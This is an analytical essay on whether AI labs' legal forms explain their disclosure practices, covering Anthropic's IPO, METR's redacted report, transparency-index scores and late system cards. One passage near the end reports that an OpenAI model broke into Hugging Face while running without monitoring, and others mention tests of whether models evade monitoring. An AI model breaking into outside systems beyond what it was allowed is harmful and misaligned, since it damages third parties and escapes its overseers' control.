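Going public also gave Anthropic a reason to say less. When the L.A. Times asked about the prospectus, the company declined to comment, citing quiet-period rules. Those rules did not stop it from publishing technical information. In September, while regulators were reviewing its draft prospectus, it released *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which gave figures on how much of its research AI performs, how well staff oversee AI agents, and how it divides its computing power. Anthropic also promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company and check such figures.

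### The redacted METR report

METR, an outside nonprofit that tests AI models, already had unusual access to Anthropic. Between August 12 and October 29, 2026, its staff studied how much AI was speeding up the company's research. They saw internal data on training, computing power and unreleased models, and interviewed employees. METR concluded that capabilities were advancing roughly twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

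The public cannot check most of the evidence. Anthropic had the right to redact anything that was not already public, and it removed much of what METR had found most informative, including the analysis of possible bottlenecks. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other AI developers advance, according to METR's summary (translated into German in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*).

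That reason could be commercial, or it could reflect a fear of speeding up a race between labs, and outsiders cannot tell which.

Milgrom's buyer cannot normally verify that a seller has reported everything. METR reduced this problem by negotiating the right to disclose that redactions had happened and whether its conclusions depended on them, and by publishing a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly what is missing, though METR conceded that they must rely on its judgment far more than is ideal.

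### Kaplan's statement on training compute

Two weeks after the listing, Anthropic disclosed some information it usually keeps private. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) reports the pretraining loss of Claude models over time. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training, before the developer teaches it to follow instructions or solve problems.

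Kaplan said that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. His co-founder Sam McCandlish clarified that this includes the later stages of training, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026). OpenAI's figure for GPT-3 was much more precise. Kaplan gave only an upper limit for a group of unnamed models, about 320 times what GPT-3 needed, and no figure for any single model.

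Even so, the limit was new information. In a reply to backslashN, the commenter Vladimir_Nesov wrote that he had estimated one generation of Claude models at about three times the limit, and he revised his estimates of their size and training downward. He also pointed out that "most" means the largest models could have used more.

The disclosure also affects how to interpret Anthropic's system cards. SB 53 requires transparency reports only for models above the same limit, so it seems the law did not require Anthropic to publish reports on most 2026 Claude models. The system cards for those models are therefore better evidence of what Anthropic discloses voluntarily than they first appear to be.

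Kaplan wrote that he was "responding in kind" to Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, so his reason for publishing had little to do with legal form. In November, Pachocki had published OpenAI's loss figures and proposed that labs use them to agree on common limits. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* puts GPT-4 at about 0.91 and the newest models below 0.8. Pachocki admitted that publishing the figures gave competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position, but considered shared safety measures more urgent.

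Public comparison may have added some pressure. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi quotes Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, thanking OpenAI for sharing more than Anthropic had. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam explains that he used little Anthropic data because the company had not released data as detailed as OpenAI's.

The exchange fits the theory that labs disclose more when they expect others to do the same. The labs also gave up fairly little. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) notes that rivals can compare the shapes of the two curves but not their heights, because each lab measures loss on its own data. The compute figure also makes Anthropic look good, because investors like to hear that a company needs less computing power than they had assumed.

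Kaplan argued against Pachocki's proposal by comparing three OpenAI models. GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have almost the same loss, but the later training stages led them to score 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's version of a general capability index. A lab could therefore publish its loss in full without revealing most of its recent progress. Kaplan wanted labs to also report capability scores and tests of whether models can evade monitoring.

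### The open statement against Anthropic

On November 18, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a statement that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company." The statement accused Anthropic of racing to be the first to build self-improving AI while warning that such AI could escape human control. At least 80 prominent people signed it, including the computer scientist Judea Pearl and Max Tegmark, co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, according to The National's *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say* (2026).

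Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company?* reports that the critics also objected to Anthropic's lobbying on AI laws and to its dropping a promise to pause. Some signatories came from competitors, including Hugging Face co-founder Thomas Wolf and xAI co-founder Igor Babuschkin.

Most of these charges concern Anthropic's conduct, but Tegmark made one about disclosure. He said that the company's leaders warn the public about self-improvement while boasting to prospective investors that it is their "competitive advantage." Anthropic's prospectus was already public when he said this. It describes a "virtuous cycle" in which each Claude helps build the next, and according to thezvi, it also claims that Anthropic would lose to rivals without this. Securities law thus let critics compare what Anthropic told investors with its public warnings, which is a gain in transparency even though it revealed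 nothing about how Claude works.

Anthropic did not immediately respond to The National's request for comment. The closest thing to a reply is an essay Amodei published on November 30. He announced that Anthropic would delay the first stage of training for its next flagship model by at least six weeks, until January, to strengthen safeguards, though smaller research runs would continue. He also argued that voluntary measures are not enough, and that US law should require labs to accept independent assessors and report serious incidents publicly, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). The essay partly addresses the charge of racing but does not address the charge about lobbying.

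### xAI's unannounced change

xAI changed its form three times in its first three years. The Future of Life Institute gives the early dates. Musk's lab incorporated in Nevada in March 2023 as an ordinary company and became a benefit corporation the next month, with the purpose of having a positive effect on society and the environment. In May 2024 it amended its charter again and gave up that status. It became part of SpaceX in February 2026.

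xAI did not announce the 2024 change. The amendment was on file in Nevada, but the news became public only in August 2025, fifteen months later, when CNBC reported it. In the meantime, xAI had joined Musk's lawsuit accusing OpenAI of betraying its founding mission, and it called itself a benefit corporation in that case. Musk was less discreet about commercial news. When xAI bought his social network X in March 2025, he announced it himself on X.

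As a benefit corporation, xAI had to report yearly on its public benefit. If its financial year followed the calendar year, the first report was due around the end of April 2024. xAI gave up the status within weeks of that date, so at most one report came due.

The table shows what xAI published about its Grok models under each form.

| Period | Legal form | Main disclosures |
|---|---|---|
| March–April 2023 | Ordinary company | None; it had no model yet |
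| April 2023–May 2024 | Benefit corporation | Weights, architecture and size of Grok-1 (314 billion parameters), but not its training data |
| May 2024–February 2026 | Ordinary company | Weights of Grok 2, a year after its launch; a safety framework; a model card for Grok 4, six weeks after its launch |
| Since February 2026 | Part of SpaceX | Financial results of the AI business, in SpaceX's prospectus |

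xAI was a benefit corporation when it made its most generous disclosure, the release of Grok-1's weights in March 2024, but there may be reasons for the release other than its legal form. Musk had sued OpenAI less than three weeks earlier, partly for being closed, and would have looked inconsistent if he had kept Grok closed too. Grok-1 was also well behind the best models, and xAI announced its successor, Grok-1.5, eleven days later without releasing its weights.

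xAI followed the same policy after it became an ordinary company. It released Grok 2's weights in August 2025, when it was already selling Grok 4. It did become less generous, in that it waited longer and attached a licence forbidding people to use Grok 2 to train other models, whereas almost anyone could use Grok-1 for anything. Its business had also become more valuable by then, so the licence is weak evidence about legal form.

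xAI disclosed more about hazards after it dropped the duty to the public in its charter. It published its safety framework and the Grok 4 model card in August 2025, more than a year after dropping that duty. Researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic had publicly criticized it for launching Grok 4 in July without any safety report, and their criticism probably did more to bring about these disclosures than the charter had.

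Joining SpaceX made xAI's finances more visible, partly through information from a customer, Anthropic. Anthropic disclosed in its prospectus that it has promised SpaceX's AI subsidiary $120.5 billion. xAI's parent therefore now earns money from a direct competitor of Grok, which changes what SpaceX would lose if Grok fell behind.

### DeepMind's bid for independence

Google bought DeepMind, a London lab, in 2014. The founders obtained a promise of an ethics board to oversee the use of their technology, but Google never publicly named its members. The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2021 that DeepMind's managers had gone on to negotiate for years for an independent legal structure. The founders thought that no single company should control very powerful AI, and one idea was to adopt a legal form that nonprofits use. Google ended the talks that spring.

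DeepMind was in a weak position to make demands of its parent company because it depended on it for nearly all its money and could not easily leave. DeepMind lost about £477 million in 2019, according to its British accounts, and in the same year another Google company wrote off £1.1 billion that DeepMind owed.

DeepMind kept publishing its research after the talks failed, which suggests that its openness had not depended on independence. In July 2021 it published AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, together with the code. In March 2022 it published the Chinchilla paper, *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, which described a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. DeepMind had trained more than 400 models to find the best balance between a model's size and the amount of text it is trained on, and the paper made the result available to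 competitors.

DeepMind began to disclose less after OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022. Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI lab, Google Brain, in April 2023, and the combined lab took over developing Google's main AI products. Its December 2023 report on the first Gemini models gave sizes only for the two smallest, which run on phones.

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported, based on interviews with current and former researchers, that DeepMind had tightened its publication rules. Papers faced tougher internal review, and those on generative AI that managers considered strategic had to wait six months. One unnamed employee said that DeepMind had stopped a paper that made Gemini look worse than GPT-4, and another on weaknesses in ChatGPT, which might have seemed hostile. A person close to DeepMind denied that it blocks papers on security flaws. The claim about the Gemini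 paper is more serious, because suppressing an unflattering comparison protects Google's reputation rather than its methods, but it rests on that one employee's account.

DeepMind still publishes a good deal about models it gives away. In March 2025, it launched Gemini 2.5 Pro without stating its size. The same month, it released the open model Gemma 3 and reported that the largest version had 27 billion parameters and was trained on 14 trillion tokens, which is enough to estimate its training compute at about 2.3 × 10^24 operations. A few months later, OpenAI, which has a quite different legal form, likewise disclosed much more about its open model gpt-oss than about GPT-5.

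DeepMind has since stayed within Google, and outsiders cannot tell whether it has relaxed the rules they know about only from its staff. It has, however, released some internal data. Decrypt reported in October 2026 that, by DeepMind's own figures, AI wrote most of its production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. Naam used such data from Google and OpenAI to argue that AI does less well on real work than forecasts suggest. DeepMind concluded that AI had not significantly sped up its progress, so the figures also helped to calm fears about self-improving AI.

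### Form, funding or market position

Legal form explains little of what these labs reveal about their systems. Anthropic stopped giving model sizes and DeepMind tightened its rules without either changing its legal form. xAI changed its legal form, but released weights both before and after.

Funding is harder to dismiss as an explanation, but it does not account for every case. Anthropic, like OpenAI, stopped disclosing model sizes while it was raising billions. DeepMind, however, has not had to raise money from outside investors since Google bought it. Google funded it both when it published Chinchilla and when it began to hold papers back, so a need for capital cannot explain that change. The arrival of ChatGPT can. Anthropic was also no longer short of cash when it redacted METR's report. According to thezvi, it had raised $141.1 billion by June 2026 and still held nearly all of it,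 although its commitments to suppliers were several times larger.

Market position best explains what the labs disclosed. They gave away what they no longer needed to sell and withheld what their main products depended on. But it does not explain why xAI disclosed more about hazards after criticism, or why Anthropic disclosed hazards even though doing so somewhat hurt its image. Close competition also does not always make labs more secretive, since Kaplan published Anthropic's loss curve because a competitor had published one first.

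## Transparency scores compared by legal form

To learn whether labs with unusual legal forms generally disclose more than ordinary companies, researchers have to score many labs on the same scale, because one lab's history can only show how that lab changed. Two groups have done this, one for transparency and one for safety practices. Neither set out to test the effect of legal form, but readers can sort the published scores by it.

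### How the transparency index works

In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), Wan, Klyman and colleagues scored 13 developers of foundation models, large AI models that people can adapt to many tasks. They checked what each company had disclosed about its flagship model against 100 indicators, each worth one point. Thirty-four indicators cover what went into the model, such as training data, human labour and computing power. Thirty cover the model itself, including its size, abilities and risks, and 36 cover what happens after release, such as who uses the model and how the company enforces its rules.

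In April 2025, the researchers asked 23 companies to report on their own practices, and seven did. For six others, including Anthropic and xAI, the researchers searched public documents and wrote the reports themselves, with help from an AI agent. The remaining ten, including Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia, declined or never replied.

Two researchers independently scored every indicator for every company. They agreed on 89.4% of the 1,300 scores and settled the other 138 by discussion. Each company then had a week to respond to its draft scores. These responses raised the average score by 9.71 points, and AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, gained 19.

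The final scores averaged 40.69, down from 58 in 2024. IBM's 95 was the highest in the index's three editions, while xAI and Midjourney, which makes an image generator, scored 14 each. Individual companies retreated less than the fall in the average suggests, because the researchers made many indicators stricter and kept only 9 of the 100 unchanged. They also added four companies, which averaged 21.5, compared with 49.2 for the nine they had scored the year before.

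Companies were most secretive about training inputs. IBM earned all 34 points, but OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI each earned at most 3, and Midjourney and Mistral earned none.

### The scores sorted by legal form

The table adds each company's legal form in mid-2025, when OpenAI was still a capped-profit company. xAI had given up its benefit corporation status a year earlier. The Future of Life Institute has recorded the legal forms of most well-known labs, but not those of Writer, AI21 Labs or Midjourney. The table lists these three as ordinary companies, which is an assumption.

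| Company | Legal form in mid-2025 | Score | Main customers | Model weights | Who wrote the report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Ordinary, listed | 95 | Businesses | Open | Company |
| Writer | Ordinary, private | 72 | Businesses | Closed | Company |
| AI21 Labs | Ordinary, private | 66 | Businesses | Open | Company |
| Anthropic | PBC with a trust above it | 46 | Both | Closed | Researchers |
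| Google | Ordinary, listed | 41 | Both | Closed | Company |
| Amazon | Ordinary, listed | 39 | Businesses | Closed | Company |
| OpenAI | Capped-profit company under a nonprofit | 35 | Both | Closed | Company |
| DeepSeek | Ordinary, private | 32 | Both | Open | Researchers |
| Meta | Ordinary, listed | 31 | Consumers | Open | Company |
| Alibaba | Ordinary, listed | 26 | Both | Open | Researchers |
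| Mistral | Ordinary, private | 18 | Both | Closed | Researchers |
| Midjourney | Ordinary, private | 14 | Consumers | Closed | Researchers |
| xAI | Ordinary, private | 14 | Both | Closed | Researchers |

Anthropic and OpenAI averaged 40.5, and the eleven ordinary companies averaged 40.7. On the face of it, legal form made no difference at all.

This result is fragile. IBM alone raises the ordinary companies' average by more than 5 points, and an error about one company's charter can create a gap of more than 10 points in either direction. In May 2025, xAI described itself in court as a benefit corporation. Relying on that description would put the unusual labs at 31.7 and the rest at 43.4. If Writer is a PBC, the unusual labs would instead lead by 51 to 37.6.

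The difference between listed and private companies also depends on IBM. The five listed companies averaged 46.4 and the eight private ones 37.1, but without IBM the listed average falls to 34.3.

### What two labs can show

With only two unusual labs, chance could easily produce a gap in scores or hide one. A permutation test measures how easily chance could produce a gap. It assumes that legal form has no effect on disclosure, so any other pair of labs could equally well have had the unusual forms instead of Anthropic and OpenAI. The p-value is the share of all possible pairs that score at least as high as Anthropic and OpenAI. By convention, researchers treat a difference as more than luck only if the p-value is below 0.05.

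The members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry-backed nonprofit that works on AI safety, are probably the fairest group for comparison. Wan and colleagues scored five of them: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. All five are rich, influential developers, and five labs make ten pairs:

(5 × 4) / 2 = 10

If Anthropic and OpenAI had taken the top two places, only one of the ten possible pairs, their own, would have scored that high, giving p = 1/10 = 0.10. This is the lowest possible value, so even perfect separation between the unusual labs and the ordinary ones would miss the usual threshold of 0.05. A researcher who had not predicted the direction in advance would have to double the figure to 0.20.

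The actual scores are far from perfectly separated by legal form. Anthropic and OpenAI together score 81 points. Of the other nine possible pairs, only Anthropic with Google and Anthropic with Amazon reach 81, so p = 3/10 = 0.30.

Using all 13 companies gives 78 pairs and a lowest possible p-value of 0.013, so a clear answer is possible. But this larger group mixes companies that have little in common, and the result changes considerably depending on which group is used.

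| Labs compared | Average of Anthropic and OpenAI | Average of the others | Pairs scoring at least as high | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 13 | 40.5 | 40.7 | 34 of 78 | 0.44 |
| Five members of the Frontier Model Forum | 40.5 | 37.0 | 3 of 10 | 0.30 |
| Seven that serve both consumers and businesses | 40.5 | 26.2 | 2 of 21 | 0.10 |

The lead in the last row may partly reflect missing reports. Four of the five ordinary companies in that comparison (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI) filed no report, which tends to lower a company's score.

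The test also counts Anthropic and OpenAI as two separate observations, but they may be closer to one than two. Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI and brought its publication policy with them. The two labs got the same result on 85 of the 100 indicators. OpenAI earned only two points that Anthropic did not, for its bug bounty and its policy on deleting users' data.

### Open about hazards, closed about training

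Differences can cancel out in a total score. Ten of the 100 indicators cover risks and the safeguards against them, such as whether a company tests for risks before release and publishes the results. The table compares these ten with the indicators on training inputs.

| Frontier Model Forum member | Training inputs (of 34) | Risks and safeguards (of 10) | Total (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 3 | 7 | 46 |
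| OpenAI | At most 3 | 7 | 35 |
| Amazon | More than 3 | 5 | 39 |
| Google | More than 3 | 3 | 41 |
| Meta | More than 3 | 1 | 31 |

The two labs with unusual legal forms disclosed more about hazards and less about training than any of the labs they were compared with. Among all 13 companies, only IBM, with 9 points, scored higher on hazards. Only Anthropic, OpenAI and IBM published evidence of how well their safeguards worked.

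Wan and colleagues report 15 categories, and a given pair of labs will stand out in at least one category if there are enough of them. But both the theory of races between labs and OpenAI's 2018 Charter predicted this particular pattern, so it is more interesting than its p-value of 0.10 alone would make it.

This pattern still does not show that legal form is the cause. The founders' beliefs would produce the same pattern under any charter. The labs' finances might also explain part of it. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic depended on selling access to their models, whereas Amazon, Google and Meta had other large businesses and less to lose if a training method became public. That would explain why OpenAI and Anthropic were secretive about training, but not why they were open about hazards.

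### What else goes with a high score

Transparency scores are much more closely related to who a company's customers are than to its legal form. The four companies that sell mainly to businesses averaged 68, the seven that serve both businesses and consumers averaged 30.3, and the two that serve mainly consumers averaged 22.5. Wan and colleagues suggest that a business that builds a product on another company's model takes on that model's risks, so it asks about training data and safety tests before buying. Few people who chat with a model ask for this information.

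The scoring rules may account for part of that gap. A company could earn a point by stating that it lacked certain information and naming whoever had it. IBM and Writer did this for several questions about how people use their models, because their customers hold the data. Writer earned all five points for usage data, while OpenAI earned one. But the gap between companies that sell to businesses and the rest is widest on training inputs, where this rule helps those companies much less.

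Companies that release their model weights also scored higher, averaging 50 against 34.9 for the others. Within this group, IBM and AI21 Labs averaged 80.5, while the better-known Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta averaged 29.7. DeepSeek earned no points for monitoring its flagship model after release, although anyone can download the model and count its parameters.

Scores also differed by who wrote the report. Companies that filed their own averaged 54.1, while those whose reports the researchers wrote averaged 25. A company can include information in its report that no outsider could have found, but secretive companies are probably also less willing to file one. To separate these two explanations, Wan and colleagues looked at six indicators that depend on something inherently public, such as a change log or downloadable weights. Companies that filed reports still scored higher on these, with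 4.6 points to 3.5, so both explanations seem to be partly right.

Anthropic scored highest among the six companies that did not file, and OpenAI scored second lowest among the seven that did. Compared with companies in the same filing group, Anthropic therefore looks unusually open and OpenAI unusually closed. This difference is hard to explain with any theory that puts the two in the same category.

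### Whether transparency is a matter of choice

Wan and colleagues attribute most of the variation to what they call organizational choice. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025), an article by four of the researchers, goes further, saying that the main factor is how highly a company prioritizes transparency, not industry-wide incentives. Their argument rests on the range of scores. IBM disclosed everything the index covers about training inputs and Mistral disclosed none of it, so competition does not make such disclosure impossible, and neither customers nor the law require it.

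This is a good argument against pressures that affect every company equally, but a much weaker one against pressures that differ between companies. The researchers' own explanation of why companies that supply businesses score highly is a pressure of the second kind. IBM also had less to protect. It told the researchers that its model had cost about $10 million in total, including $2 million for the final pretraining run, and Writer put its own model at $7 million to $8 million. These sums are small next to the billions that the leading labs raise. Wan and colleagues note that the developers of the models thought to have used the most computing power reveal the least about it. In the terms of the worked example, IBM may have chosen openness because its proprietary cost was low.

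A company's charter could help shape its priorities, so legal form and choice may both explain what it discloses. An ordinary listed company can disclose nearly everything, as IBM did, and a PBC can withhold information for commercial reasons. According to Anthropic's entry, the information for 27 of the 100 indicators is proprietary, and withholding it protects "competitive advantages and intellectual property." Google gave similar reasons for not revealing its training compute, saying that competitors could learn about its approach and attackers might reverse-engineer the model.

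### The same labs over three years

Wan and colleagues report scores from every edition for all five Frontier Model Forum members. None of the five changed its legal form between the first edition and its assessment for the third.

| Lab | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 |
| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 |
| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 |
| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46 |
| Amazon | 12 | 41 | 39 |

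In two years Meta fell from first to last of the five and Anthropic rose from fourth to first. These shifts must have had causes other than a change of legal form, and changes to the index were one of them. In 2024 companies could submit new information for the first time, and did so for an average of 16.6 indicators. The 2025 edition replaced or revised most of the indicators.

But some companies did disclose less. OpenAI named Microsoft as its supplier of computing power in 2024 but did not name a supplier in 2025. Meta published a technical report for its Llama 2 model but not for Llama 4.

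Anthropic and OpenAI averaged 6.7 points more than the other three companies in 2023, 0.7 more in 2024 and 3.5 more in 2025. Legal form could have contributed to these differences, but its effect would have to be small compared with the changes of 20 or 30 points in individual companies' scores while their legal forms stayed the same.

### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades nine labs on 37 indicators in six areas, appears to give a much clearer result. Seven outside experts graded the areas they knew about, using evidence collected up to June 3, 2026, and the institute averaged their grades. On a scale where an A is worth 4, Anthropic scored 2.66, OpenAI 2.28, Google DeepMind 2.01 and Meta 1.32. The Chinese labs Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud followed, then xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral.

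By that time OpenAI was also a public benefit corporation (PBC), and the only two labs under a trust or nonprofit took the top two places. Nine labs make 36 possible pairs, so the probability of these two taking the top places by chance is 1/36 (p ≈ 0.03). This is the only overall comparison to pass the usual 0.05 threshold.

The test is circular because one indicator, "Company Structure & Mandate," measures whether a lab's legal and governance set-up includes enforceable commitments to put safety before profit. Anthropic and OpenAI can therefore gain credit for having a trust or a nonprofit in control, whether or not it changes what they do. Outsiders cannot subtract this credit because the experts chose their own weights for the indicators and the institute keeps their individual grades confidential.

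Excluding the governance and accountability area avoids the most direct circularity. Anthropic still leads, and OpenAI stays narrowly ahead of DeepMind. OpenAI and DeepMind received the same grade in three of the remaining five areas, and OpenAI was one grade step higher in the other two, including safety framework, where it received a C+ and DeepMind a C.

Information sharing is the graded area closest to disclosure. Anthropic got a B+, OpenAI and DeepMind both got a B-, and no other lab did better than a D+. Two of the 36 possible pairs of labs score as high as Anthropic and OpenAI, counting that pair itself, which gives a p-value of 0.06. This suggests a link between legal form and information sharing, though DeepMind got the same grade as OpenAI without an unusual legal form. The experts also knew which lab they were grading, and a lab's reputation for good governance may have influenced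 them.

The ten information-sharing indicators in this index include publishing a model's standing instructions, signing voluntary codes, reporting incidents to governments, supporting AI safety laws and answering the institute's survey. None covers a model's size, training data or computing power. This explains how DeepSeek could get a D- here after finishing only three points behind OpenAI in the transparency index, where its published training details counted.

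### Nonprofits and fully open models

Neither index includes a nonprofit lab such as Ai2. Wan and colleagues excluded nonprofits and universities because "their practices naturally differ from profit-seeking companies." This is reasonable if the aim is to compare companies, but a test of legal form would need to measure that difference instead of assuming it.

Openness indexes record which parts of a system outsiders can obtain and use, usually regardless of who made it. In *Rethinking open source generative AI* (2024), the best-known early example, Andreas Liesenfeld and Mark Dingemanse of Radboud University judged more than 45 systems on 14 features, including training data, code, weights, documentation and licence. The most open systems included OLMo, a language model from Ai2, and BLOOMZ, from a large volunteer research project coordinated by Hugging Face. Llama 2, which Meta advertised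 as open source, ranked near the bottom because Meta had released little besides the weights.

Of the 13 companies in the transparency index, only IBM released code that outsiders can use to train its flagship model, and only IBM gave enough detail for them to replicate the training data. The nonprofit Ai2 routinely publishes both for its OLMo models. Another nonprofit, EleutherAI, released its Pythia models in 2023 with the training data and 154 saved stages of each model's training, so that researchers could study how a model's abilities develop.

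This is the largest difference between legal forms in any of these comparisons, and it concerns system facts, which commercial labs guard most closely. But Ai2 and EleutherAI differ from those labs in more than legal form. They do not depend on selling access to a leading model, so they lose little if a competitor copies their methods. Their purpose is research, and their funders are paying for openness.

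Two cases suggest that these differences matter more than the ban on distributing profits. OpenAI was a nonprofit when it first withheld the full GPT-2 model. Hugging Face, an ordinary company, published the weights, data mixture and training settings of its small language model SmolLM3 in 2025. Hugging Face earns money from services for people who use open models, so openness supports its business. A nonprofit that sold a leading model, or an ordinary company that gave one away with all its data, would be a better test, but neither appears in the scores.

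### Obstacles to a better comparison

Scoring more labs would help less than one might expect, because scores vary so much among labs with the same form. The standard deviation of the 13 transparency scores, a measure of their spread, is about 24 points. Suppose that an unusual legal form really adds 10 points to a lab's score. For a study to have an 80% chance of detecting this at the 0.05 level, each group would need roughly

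2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (24/10)² ≈ 90 labs

Far fewer than 90 leading labs have unusual legal forms, and the number may never reach 90. Industries with thousands of both nonprofits and companies allow much better studies.

A larger sample would also not remove selection effects. Anthropic, for example, was a PBC from the start, so its founders' disclosure habits cannot be measured at the company under another legal form.

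Labs also choose whether to take part in the index. Only 30% of the companies contacted in 2025 agreed to file reports, down from 74% the year before, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). If the most secretive companies are the most likely to refuse, the index makes the industry look more open than it is, and any comparison of legal forms depends on which companies dropped out.

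Comparing a lab with itself avoids some of these problems, but labs rarely change one thing at a time. In the AI Safety Index, xAI fell from fourth place in the winter 2025 edition to seventh in summer 2026. Between the two editions it became part of SpaceX, but it also, for the first time, failed to return the institute's survey, and the experts criticised it over reports that people had used its Grok model to make sexual images of minors. Its fall therefore may not show that subsidiaries behave worse. Over the same period, Meta rose from sixth to fourth without changing its legal form.

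New laws will also complicate comparisons in later editions. Wan and colleagues designed some of their indicators to match the official template for the EU's compulsory training-data summaries, and they expect those summaries to raise scores. If they are right, labs' scores will become more similar on training data, where they now differ most, regardless of legal form.

Labs also dispute the measures. When Mistral came last in the AI Safety Index, it objected that the framework did not suit how it develops models, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. Mistral is known for models that anyone can download and modify. The objection is partly fair, because one indicator gives credit for preventing users from training away a model's safeguards, which is very hard once they have the weights. But a company that releases weights can still publish a safety framework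 and answer a survey, and Mistral did neither. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, said it had contacted Mistral many times. The transparency index assessed one of Mistral's closed models and gave it 18 points.

The transparency index also has a weighting problem. Each indicator counts for one point, so a company gains as much for naming its cloud provider as for releasing its model weights. A researcher who wants to reproduce a model would weight training inputs most heavily and rank OpenAI and Anthropic below Meta, while a regulator worried about dangerous abilities would give more weight to risk tests and safeguards and rank both companies well above Meta.

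## Disclosure when rivals are close

AI labs have promised to disclose more than the law required. In July 2023, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies promised the White House they would publish reports on their significant new models. In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, these four labs and xAI also agreed to publish safety frameworks. Such promises are easier to keep when no rival is close. In 2025, when the leading labs were releasing competing models within weeks of one another, OpenAI, Google and xAI each released models without a system card or published the card late.

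### Late and missing system cards

| Model | Legal form of the lab | Released | System card | What was missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep research (OpenAI) | Capped-profit company | February 2, 2025 | February 25, 2025 | Any card for 23 days |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | Ordinary company | March 25, 2025 | April 16, 2025 | Any card for 22 days |
| Llama 4 (Meta) | Ordinary company | April 5, 2025 | Same day | A technical report |
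| GPT-4.1 (OpenAI) | Capped-profit company | April 14, 2025 | None | The whole card |
| Claude Opus 4 (Anthropic) | PBC with a trust above it | May 22, 2025 | Same day | Model size; details of training data |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | Ordinary company | July 9, 2025 | August 20, 2025 | Any card for six weeks |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | Capped-profit company | August 7, 2025 | Same day | Model size; details of training data |
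| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | PBC under a nonprofit | September 2026 | Risk rating on September 1, before release | Model size |

Google told TechCrunch that it had not published a model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro because the release was "experimental," although the public could use the model. The first version of the card did not mention the safety framework Google uses to test for dangerous abilities. Sixty British parliamentarians later accused Google of breaking the promises it made in Seoul. Google denied the accusation.

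OpenAI said GPT-4.1 did not need a system card because it was not a frontier model. The next day, in *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI promised to keep publishing its safety findings "with each frontier model release." OpenAI decides which models count as frontier models, so it also decides which releases the promise covers. The post listed deep research, a tool that writes long reports from web sources, among the releases for which OpenAI had already published such findings, although that card came three weeks after the tool's release.

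OpenAI and Google skipped or delayed system cards when they could call a model minor or experimental. Haste alone does not explain these gaps, because OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a card but published one with o3, a stronger model, two days later.

The labs' disclosure records in 2025 do not consistently match their legal forms. Anthropic, a PBC, published its cards on time for Claude Opus 4 and, three months earlier, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. But OpenAI, which was controlled by a nonprofit, had one late card and one missing card, a record about as poor as Google's.

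Publishing on time has been weaker evidence of a lab's intentions since SB 53 took effect in January 2026. The table's only 2026 release is OpenAI's, so it cannot show whether Google and xAI have become more prompt.

### OpenAI's warnings about Astra

In 2026, OpenAI disclosed a serious hazard weeks before it had a product to release. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reported on August 10 that OpenAI could not rule out rating Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity, the highest level in its safety framework. A model at this level can find unknown flaws in well-protected systems and exploit them with little or no human help. OpenAI paused any work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules.

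A week later, OpenAI gave more detail about the effects of its precautions. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI had paused about two weeks of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, and put its largest training run on hold. New monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing power the company needed. OpenAI also admitted that it had not been running such monitoring on the model that broke into Hugging Face, because it had underestimated the model's abilities.

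OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating on September 1 in *Path to Astra*. In November it gave the same rating to GPT-6 Cyber, a model for finding and exploiting security flaws, and offered the model only to a small group of vetted customers, as CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reported. It then disclosed in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it was holding back another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, to allow more time to meet its safety standards.

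These delays came at a commercially awkward time. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) says both labs were trying to convince investors that their businesses were growing fast while assuring governments that their models were safe. But OpenAI also had reasons to be candid that any company would share. The Hugging Face break-in had put it under scrutiny, and a Critical rating also advertises a model's capabilities. The episode shows that a lab can disclose hazards and slow down while its rivals are close, but not that OpenAI did so because it is a PBC.

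### Exceptions for competitors

Several labs have written exceptions into their safety frameworks for when a competitor moves first.

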